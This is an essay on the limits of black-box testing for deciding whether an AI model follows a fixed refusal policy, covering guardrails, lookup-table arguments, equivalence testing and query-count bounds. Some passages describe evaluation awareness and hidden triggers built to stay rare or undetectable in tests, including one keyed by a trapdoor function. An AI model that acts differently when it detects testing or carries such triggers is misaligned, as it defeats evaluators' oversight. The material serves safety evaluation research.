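# What queries alone can show about whether an AI model follows a fixed policy

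## What the question asks and what a tester can see

In black-box testing, a tester studies an AI system only by writing prompts and reading the answers. The tester cannot see the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), the computations that use them, or the surrounding software. Testers often want to know whether a system's refusals, or its answers in general, come from a fixed policy. For example, a regulator who has watched a chatbot refuse a hundred dangerous requests has to judge what it will do with the next one, and that judgement depends on an assumption about what produced the refusals.

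Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's front door without her knowing, and the chatbot replies, "I can't help with that." A friend says the chatbot must have a fixed policy on break-ins. The friend could mean any of four things, and different evidence would count against each.

- The policy is unchanging. The same request, at the same point in the same conversation, has the same chance of a refusal next month as today, and for one user as for another. A shift in that chance would count against the claim. One refusal followed by one helpful answer would not, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random, and a system that refuses 70% of the time on every date will produce both.
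- The policy is rule-bound. Refusals follow a rule that somebody could write down, such as "refuse help with entering a building without the owner's consent". Two requests that fall on the same side of the rule and get different treatment count against it. The tester has to state the rule before looking for such a pair, since a rule written afterwards can always make room for the exception.
- A separate component enforces the policy. Something other than the main model blocked the request or replaced the answer. A refusal that picks up small details from earlier in the conversation is evidence against this, though weak evidence, because the separate component may itself be a language model that reads the conversation.
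- The policy is the same inside and outside tests. It fails if a request gets a refusal when the prompt looks like an examination and help when the same request looks like ordinary use. Researchers call dependence on such cues evaluation awareness.

A system can fit one of these descriptions but not another. If a company updates its filter every morning, its policy is separately enforced but keeps changing. A model with frozen weights may refuse so erratically that nobody can state the rule. "Refuse whenever the prompt looks like a test" is a valid rule and may never change, but a system that follows it behaves differently inside and outside tests.

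### Query access, transcripts and guardrails

Query access, or black-box access, lets a tester choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, but not its weights, activations (the intermediate values it computes) or code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish it from white-box access, which exposes the weights and activations, and from forms of grey-box access, which expose less, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its words. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, outside auditors' access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries.

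Queries still have advantages, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An auditor can use them to test situations that have not yet arisen, without a theory of how the system works inside. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, because queries show only the behaviour of whichever model was answering when the tester sent them. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 96 endpoints (the network addresses at which companies offer a model) through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 of them, but one endpoint that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4.

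The transcript is the finite record of queries sent and answers received, and it can also include billing data, which Parikh checked. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Models split text into tokens differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. The surplus was the same on every message, so some fixed text was reaching Grok ahead of the user's question. Parikh could not tell from the bills whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it.

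A policy maps everything the system has received so far, including hidden text of this kind, to a probability distribution over its next output. After the question about the neighbour's door, for instance, a policy might put 0.7 on some form of refusal and spread the remaining 0.3 over other answers. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) writes this as π(a | h, z), the probability of response a given the history h of messages and replies and any other information z available to the system at that moment. The tester sees h, but much of z is hidden.

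A guardrail is a component outside the main model that can block a request or replace the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page in its developer documentation, explains that several of its Claude models come with guardrails called safety classifiers, which can decline a request. The developer's program then receives a normal response with a field that reads "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The response contains no text if the classifier acted before the model produced any. Harmless requests can also trigger the classifiers. In earlier documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic told developers to supply their own message to the user. So "I can't help with that" on a user's screen may come from the main model or from a programmer at another company who wrote it once for all blocked requests.

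Casper and colleagues note that query access does not let an auditor study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. Anthropic's refusal field is a partial exception because the company chose to report it, but a tester using someone else's app sees only the text of the reply.

### When the question has no content

In the broadest sense, a chatbot follows a fixed policy if engineers freeze its weights and write down the full state of everything around it, because any history of messages then leads to some distribution over the next output. Even a program that ignores the request and flips a coin has a fixed policy, since it refuses with probability one half and complies otherwise, whatever the history.

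Even a system that changes every day follows a fixed policy if the date counts as one of its inputs. Let π_t(y | h) be the probability of output y after history h on day t, and define a new policy π*(y | h, t) as equal to π_t(y | h). This new policy is fixed because it takes the day as an input. If the date is allowed as an input, then, no transcript could count against the claim that a system follows a fixed policy.

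The claim that a model follows a fixed policy becomes testable when someone specifies which inputs the policy may depend on. For example, the claim that refusals depend only on the visible conversation can be false in several ways for commercial systems. Anthropic lets developers opt into a fallback, in which a second model answers requests that classifiers block the first from answering. For about an hour afterward, the service sends later turns of that conversation straight to the second model. The same conversation can therefore go to one model at noon and another at two o'clock, with no change to any weights. Server load is another hidden input, because it affects how many requests a server processes together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. Parikh cites earlier work in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero, the setting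 that should remove randomness.

### Why a transcript cannot identify a mechanism

Even after a tester has settled which inputs count and collected a long transcript, the transcript will be consistent with more than one system. Two arguments show this, both decades older than today's language models.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. The experimenter chooses the inputs and observes the outputs but cannot see inside the machine. Moore proved that for any experiment on any such machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same result, but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original.

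A copy of the machine could include a counter that makes it behave identically to the original for 1,000 inputs and then reply differently to the next. An experiment with only 1,000 inputs could not tell the two apart. The copy needs roughly a thousand times as many states as the original, but still a finite number. A longer experiment would reveal the difference, but a copy with a bigger counter would pass that experiment too. Similarly, a chatbot could refuse a thousand dangerous requests and grant the next one.

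Moore's alternative machine eventually behaves differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described one that never has to. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Block notes that only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Imagine that a very large team lists all of those in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the interrogator types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. In a variant, the team stores a tree with one reply at each branch. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although either version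 would converse sensibly for an hour.

The trick works on refusals, and for a short test it takes very little storage. In the example below, one system estimates the harm a request could do and acts on that estimate. The other stores three replies, each indexed by the whole conversation up to that point.

| Request | In the deliberating system | In the lookup table | Reply in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
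| How to get into one's own house after losing the key | Harm estimate low | Entry 1 matches | Call a locksmith |
| How to open a neighbour's door without her knowing | Harm estimate high | Entry 2 matches | "I can't help with that." |
| The neighbour is on holiday and wants her cat fed, but the key she lent is lost | Harm estimate lower, story impossible to check | Entry 3 matches | Phone her and ask who has a spare |

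The two transcripts are identical. A fourth request would expose the table unless its maker had guessed that request in advance. The maker needs many more entries to cover every request the tester might choose. If the tester picks each request from a list of 1,000, a table that covers any conversation of three requests needs 1,000 + 1,000² + 1,000³ entries, a little over a billion.

Block himself raises the objection that free conversation would involve far too many strings. Using figures he admits are arbitrary, he supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses a hundred of them. That makes 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Another objection is that the team must know the length of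 the test beforehand. He replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

Philosophers still dispute what the machine proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply from 2005, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that anyone who uses the example should mean a truly exhaustive table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber denies that such a machine could exist.

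For a tester, the size of the table matters more than the nature of intelligence. Block needed the table only to be logically possible, but a tester is dealing with a real machine, which has limited storage. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile the standard view, that passing the test does not suffice for intelligence, with the strong sense that a pass would show something. One way to do that is to ask for statistical evidence instead of logical proof. A table with a trillion entries would cover one in a thousand of Block's 10^15 sentences. If the tester draws three opening sentences at random after the table is complete, there is a one in a billion chance that it contains all three.

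That calculation helps much less with refusals. Detailed, apt answers to unforeseen questions are hard to store in advance, but "I can't help with that" fits almost any request. A one-line program that always prints it will match an unbroken run of refusals of any length. A test of refusals therefore needs to mix requests that should be answered with requests that should be refused.

### What a tester can still conclude

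Under both arguments, a transcript can still disprove some claims. If someone claims that a chatbot never explains how to open a neighbour's door, one such explanation refutes the claim, whatever mechanism produced it. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar distinction, arguing that finite tests can find violations and describe behaviour under the tested conditions, but can't single out one policy from all those that would have passed.

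The class shrinks when the tester knows something about the system beforehand. Suppose the system is one of N known deterministic machines, the tester can reset it at will, and any two of the N differ on some sequence of inputs. Then the tester can identify the system in at most N − 1 runs. In each run, the tester picks two remaining candidates and sends a sequence on which they differ, and the reply rules out at least one of them. A tester who knows an upper limit on the number of internal states can make such a list, because only finitely many different machines with finitely many inputs and outputs are within the limit. Moore's experimenter could not rule out the copy with the counter because it had more states than the original and there was no limit on how many it could have.

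Parikh shows that the approach works on real systems that answer at random. He asked 94 language models 96 questions, such as "Name a sound", each to be answered in one word, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, he finds which of the 94 would most probably have produced its answers. With forty answers, he identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. A short system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message) lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. He also used the method to catch the false Maverick. The advertised model ranked 91st out of 94 in how likely it was to have produced the endpoint's answers. The endpoint also identified itself as Gemma 4, and its bills showed Gemma 4's token counts.

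Such a method always returns a name from the list, even when the right one is missing. One endpoint advertised as DeepSeek V4 Flash was identified, by a narrow margin, as Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from another developer. The identification changed in a later run, and Parikh warns against assuming that it shows which model was actually served.

The same caution applies to refusals. Suppose a tester has two explanations for the reply about the neighbour's door: a filter blocks any message containing the word "door", or the model responds to the lack of consent. Asking how to paint a door separates them, since only the filter would block that question. If the chatbot gives advice on primer, the tester can rule out the word filter. The consent explanation remains possible, as do other explanations the tester has not thought of.

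## Deciding what counts as the same behaviour

A tester checks whether a chatbot has a fixed policy by comparing two sets of answers. The tester can compare this month's refusals with last month's to see whether they have changed, or with the refusals a rule would produce to see whether they follow that rule. A test for evaluation awareness compares one system's answers under two sets of cues. Perfect matches are rare, so the tester should decide what counts as a match before sending the first prompt.

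### Four standards of sameness

The strictest standard is identical output on every input, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls functional equivalence. It suits a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, such as most image classifiers. A chatbot that refuses the question about the neighbour's door 70% of the time fails this standard even when compared with itself. If a tester asks twice in fresh conversations, the chance that the chatbot refuses both times or neither time is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

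A more tolerant standard allows small errors and rare exceptions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define two models f and g as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr_{x∈S} [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Two models can count as behaving the same if their outputs, f(x) and g(x), differ by at most ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. The outputs have to be numbers, so for refusals f(x) could be the probability that last month's chatbot refuses prompt x, and g(x) the probability that this month's does. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the refusal probability could change by up to five percentage points on 99% of prompts, and by any amount on the other 1%.

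Equal output distributions are the natural form of functional equivalence for systems that answer at random. On every input, both systems must have the same probability of giving each answer. This is looser than requiring identical output, because individual answers may differ, but it is stricter than the (ε, δ) standard in that it allows no exceptions.

Under the loosest standard, two systems behave the same if a tester with limited queries and computing power cannot tell them apart. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) defines this standard.

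The tester also has to decide what counts as an output. If an update's only change is to replace "I can't help with that" with "Sorry, that's not something I can do", the two versions differ when the tester compares exact text but match when the tester records only whether the chatbot refused.

A claim can take many queries to check even when it allows some tolerance. Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million queries to copy a network of about 100,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. To measure how closely such copies matched the originals at δ = 10⁻⁹, they ran both on a billion inputs, over 300 times as many as the copying took, and recorded the largest difference between outputs. That figure is only an estimate, because if the outputs differed by more than that amount on exactly one input in a billion, a random sample of a billion would miss every such input about 37% of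 the time.

The choice of S matters too. Carlini and colleagues included every possible setting of the pixels in S, and nearly all of those images look like static. Two networks could agree on a billion images of static and still disagree on every legible digit. Carlini and colleagues ruled that out for this network by using the weights of both networks to bound the error on all inputs at 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million, but a tester with only query access can't do this because they don't have the weights.

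### Exact equivalence and hidden states

Engineers studied exact equivalence long before chatbots, in a field called conformance testing. The tester has a specification, a complete description of a machine with finitely many internal states, and wants to know whether a black box behaves the same way on every possible sequence of inputs. Because of machines like Moore's copy with a counter, the tester needs a limit on how many states the black box can have. Vasilevskii (1973) and, independently, Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978) showed that with such a limit, a finite set of tests chosen in advance is enough.

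Their technique is now known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate it with a four-state machine that can be read as a simple filter. Every message is either risky or harmless, and the filter has a status light that the tester can always see. According to the specification, the light is red when the second-to-last message was risky, and green otherwise. The tester needs a way to reach each state and a way to tell the states apart. Here, the tester can tell them apart by checking the light, sending one more risky message, and checking the light again.

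| Messages so far | Light now | Light after one more risky message |
|---|---|---|
| None | Green | Green |
| Risky | Green | Red |
| Risky, risky | Red | Red |
| Risky, harmless | Red | Green |

The tester can check the black box against the specification with five conversations, each starting from a reset: HR, RRRR, RRHR, RHRR and RHHR, where R is a risky message and H is a harmless one. If the light behaves as specified throughout, the black box has at least four states, because the four rows of the table are all different. If the tester also knows that it has no more than four, it has exactly four. The same conversations show where each message leads from each state, because the tester can identify the new state from the light and one more risky message. The tester then knows the starting state, the light in every state and the effect of every message, so the black box will match the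 specification in conversations of any length.

The W-method brings the black box to a known state, sends it a sequence of messages, and then checks which state it has ended up in. If the black box may have k more states than the specification, the method has to try every sequence of up to k + 1 messages. For this filter, that takes 5 × 2^k conversations, which is 5,120 for ten extra states and about 5.2 million for twenty.

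Twenty extra states is a small allowance. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If the filter stored five more yes-or-no facts about the user, it could have 128 states, 124 more than specified, and the test would take about 10³⁸ conversations. The test grows even faster with more kinds of message, because in the worst-case formula in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), each extra state multiplies the test's length by the number of possible inputs. With a list of 1,000 prompts, each extra state in that formula makes the test 1,000 times longer.

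The tester also needs a reason to believe the limit. Chow left it to human judgement, usually based on the design at hand. An engineer with a diagram of a telephone switch can reasonably make that judgement, but nobody has such a diagram for a commercial chatbot. Peleska (2008) observes that every real system is finite because its hardware is, but that the limit set by the hardware is far too large for equivalence testing to be practical. Chow also assumed a machine whose next state and output depend only on its current state and the input, which excludes machines that answer at random.

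Instead of limiting the number of states, Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state lies within k inputs of a state that some sequence on a known list reaches. This allows a number of states that grows exponentially with k, and they prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, already give complete tests under this assumption. For a chatbot, the assumption would be that any hidden mode is at most k messages away from a familiar conversation. That is easier to argue about than a count of states, but someone could deliberately violate it by building in a mode that opens only after a long password.

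### Learning the machine from its answers

A tester without a specification can try to build one from the system's answers. The L* algorithm, introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987), does this with two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the system's output on a chosen input. Anyone can usually answer it by running the system, as *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) notes. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct. The reply is either yes or a counterexample, which is an input on which the proposed machine and the real system differ.

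L* keeps a table with a row for each sequence of messages tried and a column for each continuation. If two rows are the same, it treats the two sequences as leading to the same state. For the status-light filter, L* first tests the empty conversation and the two possible one-message conversations. The light is green in all three, so L* first proposes a one-state filter whose light never turns red.

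Suppose the equivalence query returns the counterexample RR. The empty conversation and the single risky message had the same row in the table, but another risky message turns the light red only in the second case. L* therefore adds "one more risky message" as a column. The table now has the same four distinct rows as the table above, and the second proposal is correct.

According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), the running time of L* is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct machine and the length of the longest counterexample. This is far less than the exponential work the W-method requires, but it assumes that someone supplies the counterexamples, and query access alone does not provide them. After three green lights, a tester has a proposal that fits every answer so far and no sign that it is wrong.

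The tester can search for a counterexample with the W-method, which again guarantees the result only if there is a known limit on the number of states, or by testing random inputs. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a variant, also Angluin's, that replaces equivalence queries with random membership queries. Its result is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, the proposal agrees with the system on all but a small share δ of inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs. Without an oracle or a limit on states, the tester is therefore checking for this approximate agreement instead of exact equivalence.

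### Two hardness theorems for neural networks

Exact equivalence can be just as hard to establish for a network that has no memory and turns one list of numbers into another. Jagielski and colleagues proved two theorems about this while studying model extraction, which means using a system's answers to copy it.

The first theorem concerns queries. Jagielski and colleagues divide the brightness range of each of k pixels in an image into p intervals. Choosing one interval for each pixel picks out one of p^k cells. For each cell, they construct a small network that outputs zero everywhere outside it. Three neurons per pixel produce a value that peaks at 1 inside the chosen interval and is zero outside. The network adds the k values, subtracts k − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive, which can happen only when every pixel is in its interval.

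Suppose a tester knows that the black box is one of these networks but not which one. Each query that returns zero rules out only the cell it fell in, so in the worst case the tester needs on the order of p^k queries. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so p is 256. With three pixels, the network has nine neurons of this kind and about 16.8 million cells to search. With ten pixels, it has thirty such neurons and about 10²⁴ cells.

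This difficulty disappears if the tester accepts a small δ. A network that always outputs zero agrees with any of the three-pixel networks on all but about 6 in 100 million inputs, so at δ = 10⁻⁶ it counts as equivalent to all of them before the tester sends any queries. Whether that tolerance is acceptable depends on what happens in the remaining cell. It may not matter for a digit reader, but it matters a great deal if the cell holds the one phrasing that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

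The second theorem shows that having both sets of weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Jagielski and colleagues start from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and the target 103, they would build a network with five inputs, each 0 or 1. The network adds up the numbers whose inputs are 1 and gives a nonzero output only if the sum is 103. They compare it with a network that always outputs zero. The two networks are equivalent exactly when no selection reaches the target. Here they differ on one of the 32 possible inputs, the one that selects 14, 31 and 58.

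With five numbers, anyone can check all 32 inputs, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰. Subset sum is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems with no known fast solution. A fast general test of whether two networks are equivalent could also be used to solve subset sum quickly, so testing equivalence is NP-hard too.

Both theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but they do not show that any particular pair of networks is hard to compare. Jagielski and colleagues themselves recovered the weights of some two-layer networks almost exactly. A tester who claims exact equivalence therefore has to state what makes the networks in question easier than the worst case.

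### Sameness to a limited tester

Hasan's definition sets a more modest goal. It is modelled on cryptography, where researchers judge a cipher by how well an attacker with limited resources can tell its output from random noise. Hasan compares a "teacher" model with a smaller "student" trained to imitate it, but the same test works for any two systems.

1. A referee secretly flips a coin to choose which of the two systems will answer. This is the hidden bit.
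2. The tester sends up to q prompts, drawn from or chosen with respect to a stated distribution of prompts. The tester may choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers, and has to work within a computing limit t.
3. The chosen system answers all of them.
4. The tester guesses which system it was.

The distinguishing advantage is the distance between the tester's chance of guessing correctly and one half. If a tester plays 200 rounds, with a new coin flip each time, and guesses right in 120, the accuracy is 0.60 and the estimated advantage is 0.10. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect tester has 0.5. A tester who is right only 40% of the time also has an advantage of 0.10, because reversing every guess would bring the accuracy up to 60%. (Some cryptographers double the figure so that it runs from 0 to 1.)

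The student is (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-indistinguishable from the teacher if no tester in the class 𝔸 that makes at most q queries and stays within computing limit t has an advantage greater than ε. The class might be limited, for example, to programs that read one answer at a time, or to programs that read the prompt as well.

Whether two versions count as the same can depend on how many queries the tester is allowed. Suppose last month's chatbot refused the question about the neighbour's door 70% of the time and this month's refuses it 60% of the time. A tester who can ask only once should guess "last month" after a refusal and "this month" otherwise. This is right with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, an advantage of 0.05. With 100 fresh conversations, the tester can count refusals and guess "last month" if there are more than 65. This is right about 85% of the time, an advantage of about 0.35.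 At ε = 0.1, the two versions are therefore indistinguishable with one query but easy to tell apart with a hundred. If their output distributions were equal, no number of queries would distinguish them.

Hasan tried the idea on two pairs of open models. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters taught one with 0.5 billion, and a Llama model with 3 billion taught one with 1 billion. The 5,000 prompts came from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarising, ambiguous requests and requests near a safety boundary. Hasan trained each student on its teacher's answers to 4,000 of the prompts and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

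Training made the students' answers closer in meaning to their teachers'. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the Qwen student rose from 0.788 to 0.862 and the Llama student from 0.814 to 0.874. Hasan then gave a separate Llama model a prompt with two answers, one from the Qwen teacher and one from the Qwen student, and had it identify the teacher's. Its advantage was 0.158 against the untrained student and 0.081 against the trained one, so it could still pick out the teacher more often than chance despite the higher similarity score.

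The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Those figures cover only the pairs for which the judge chose the same answer both times, because Hasan excluded the rest. The pairs he kept were 64.4% of the total before training and 53.4% after. On the excluded pairs, the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy was exactly one half. Including them lowers its advantage to about 0.10 before training and 0.04 after. Hasan gives no confidence intervals for the judge's results.

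Results for the same student also varied with the tester. Hasan trained two small language models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, to recognise whether an answer came from the teacher or the student. Against the trained Llama student, RoBERTa was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, while DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time. Anyone who had used only RoBERTa might have concluded that the student was indistinguishable from its teacher. The definition covers every tester in the class, but an experiment can try only a few, and an untried one might do better.

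Comparing full answers may be the wrong way to measure whether two models refuse the same prompts. Hasan also measured how often teacher and student agreed on whether to refuse. As the Qwen student's training set grew from 500 randomly chosen prompts to 4,000, its similarity score rose from 0.834 to 0.863, but agreement on refusals rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the teacher refused, because two models that hardly ever refuse will agree on most prompts even if they treat the dangerous ones differently.

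All of these testers judged one prompt at a time, but the game allows q queries to the same hidden system, so the students look harder to detect here than they would be in the full game. DistilBERT correctly identified whether a single answer came from the Qwen teacher or its trained student 59.8% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both models, a majority vote over its classifications on 101 randomly chosen prompts would be right about 98% of the time, raising the advantage from 0.098 to about 0.48.

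## Working out how many queries a claim needs

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 requests that it ought to refuse, and it refuses every one. It might still grant the next, but 300 refusals in a row would be unlikely if exceptions were common. If exceptions make up a share ε of the inputs the tester draws from, a random query misses them with probability 1 − ε, and m independent queries all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.049 when ε = 0.01 and m = 300. If the share were 1% or more, the chatbot would refuse all 300 requests less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%.

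The same formula gives the number of queries it takes to find an exception. Since (1 − ε)^m is never more than e^(−εm), the chance of missing every exception is at most η when

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

For a 95% chance of detection, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is very nearly 3.

| Share of inputs that are exceptions | Queries for a 95% chance of finding one | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 |
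| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, presents the one-in-a-thousand figures as the numbers of queries needed for detection, but proves only that they are enough. The exact minimums are 2,995 and 4,603.

If the tester sees one exception, keeping the 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 473 queries instead of 300. If an automated grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, finding an exception takes twice as many queries. The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the test queries, so testing 300 rewordings of the question about the neighbour's door gives very little evidence about how the model handles requests for nerve agents.

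Measuring how often exceptions occur takes far more queries than finding one. With m queries and an exception rate of ε, the typical relative error of a count is about 1/√(mε), so measuring a one-in-a-thousand rate to within about 10% takes 100,000 queries. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example from computer security. The researchers trained a second version of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write safer code for checking secret tokens. In 2,000 attempts, each version typically made no mistakes. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that the extra training had made mistakes rarer.

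### One prompt, many answers

Because chatbots answer partly at random, an exception to a policy may occur every time a prompt is sent or only in some of the answers to it. Suppose one chatbot always helps with 1% of dangerous prompts and always refuses the rest, while another has a 1% chance of helping each time it receives any dangerous prompt. A tester who sends each prompt once will see help in about 1% of cases from both. But a user who sends each prompt 300 times will get help at least once on 1% of prompts from the first chatbot and on about 95% from the second.

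Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4 the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

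An automated judge decided which of the 10,000 answers to each request were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge does not make mistakes that often on every model, but some of the increase could still come from false alarms.

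A tester who finds no exceptions therefore has to say which exception rate the result limits. One answer to each of 300 prompts limits the average rate across prompts, while 300 answers to one prompt limit the rate for that prompt only. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise separates what a few answers to a prompt show from the prompt's underlying chance of failure.

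### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava considers exceptions with a trigger, an input feature that switches the system to different behaviour. The trigger appears in at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of deployment inputs. This mismatch can arise unintentionally. For example, testers may rarely send a chatbot abusive messages, although many of its users do. A carmaker may rarely test a self-driving car in snow, then sell it to someone in a snowy region.

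The tester wants to estimate the model's average loss in deployment, where each response has a loss between 0 and 1. If a safe response has loss 0 and a harmful one has loss 1, the average is the share of harmful responses. L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.

Srivastava's first theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on the trigger. A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test source and has no access to deployment traffic. However the tester turns the answers into an estimate, for at least one of the two models the expected error is at least

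(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m inputs contains the trigger, and the two models' transcripts look the same. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by at least δL. The estimate's errors on the two models add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2. Multiplying by the probability that no input contains the trigger gives an average error of at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's proof gives half this bound because it considers only which side of the midpoint the estimate falls on.

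Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in one deployment input in ten, and always causes a harmful answer. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. A test of 1,000 inputs misses the trigger with probability 0.905, so the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. An error of that size is large compared with the difference between the safe model's true loss of 0 and the unsafe model's of 0.1. With 30,000 inputs, the bound falls to about 0.001, because a test that long will probably include the trigger.

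### Choosing prompts instead of drawing them

An adaptive tester can send any prompt and choose each one after reading the earlier answers. Srivastava's second theorem makes this freedom useless by scattering the trigger at random. A hash function, which is a rule that turns any prompt into a random-looking number, assigns each prompt a number between 0 and 1. The prompt is a trigger if its number is below ε. Srivastava draws the function from a family in which the numbers for any m prompts are independent, so earlier answers give no clue about where to look next. Each new query has probability ε of hitting a trigger, and m queries together have a probability of at most mε. The bound on the expected error is

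(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.0000225, about a thousandth of the passive bound. It is small because the scattered triggers are as rare in deployment as they are in tests. The unsafe model gives a harmful answer to about one prompt in 10,000, so a tester who declared it safe without sending any queries would be off by only about 0.0001. Srivastava accepts that this construction cannot make triggers rare in tests but common in use, so the theorem does not show that an adaptive tester can miss a large risk.

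The proof also depends on the unstated assumption that the tester's m queries make up a negligible part of deployment traffic. If users sent only ten different prompts, a tester who tried all ten would know whether any of them was a trigger.

### A trigger with a secret key

A trigger can hide a large risk from an adaptive tester only if it is common in deployment but very hard to find. Srivastava's third theorem builds such a trigger from a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, both n bits long, and it is a trigger if f(π) = x. A tester who picks both parts at random finds a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 in 10³⁹ when n is 128. Whoever runs the deployment has the key and can find a matching π for every x. Every input in deployment is then a trigger, so δ = 1.

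Under these conditions, no tester whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the key can tell the safe model from the unsafe one with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers generally believe that trapdoor functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem also requires that the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and send the pair. Much of the difficulty of finding the trigger comes from this secrecy. If the company deploying the model added a long random password to every message, a trigger that checked for the password would be just as hard to find through queries, even without a trapdoor function. In both cases, a tester who obtained one real message could set off the trigger by resending it.

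### The cost of an internal probe

Srivastava's fourth theorem leaves query access behind. The tester has a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internals to judge whether an input has activated the trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the deployment loss to within ε_R, with probability at least 1 − η, from

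m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and as many from the test source. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 62,000 of each.

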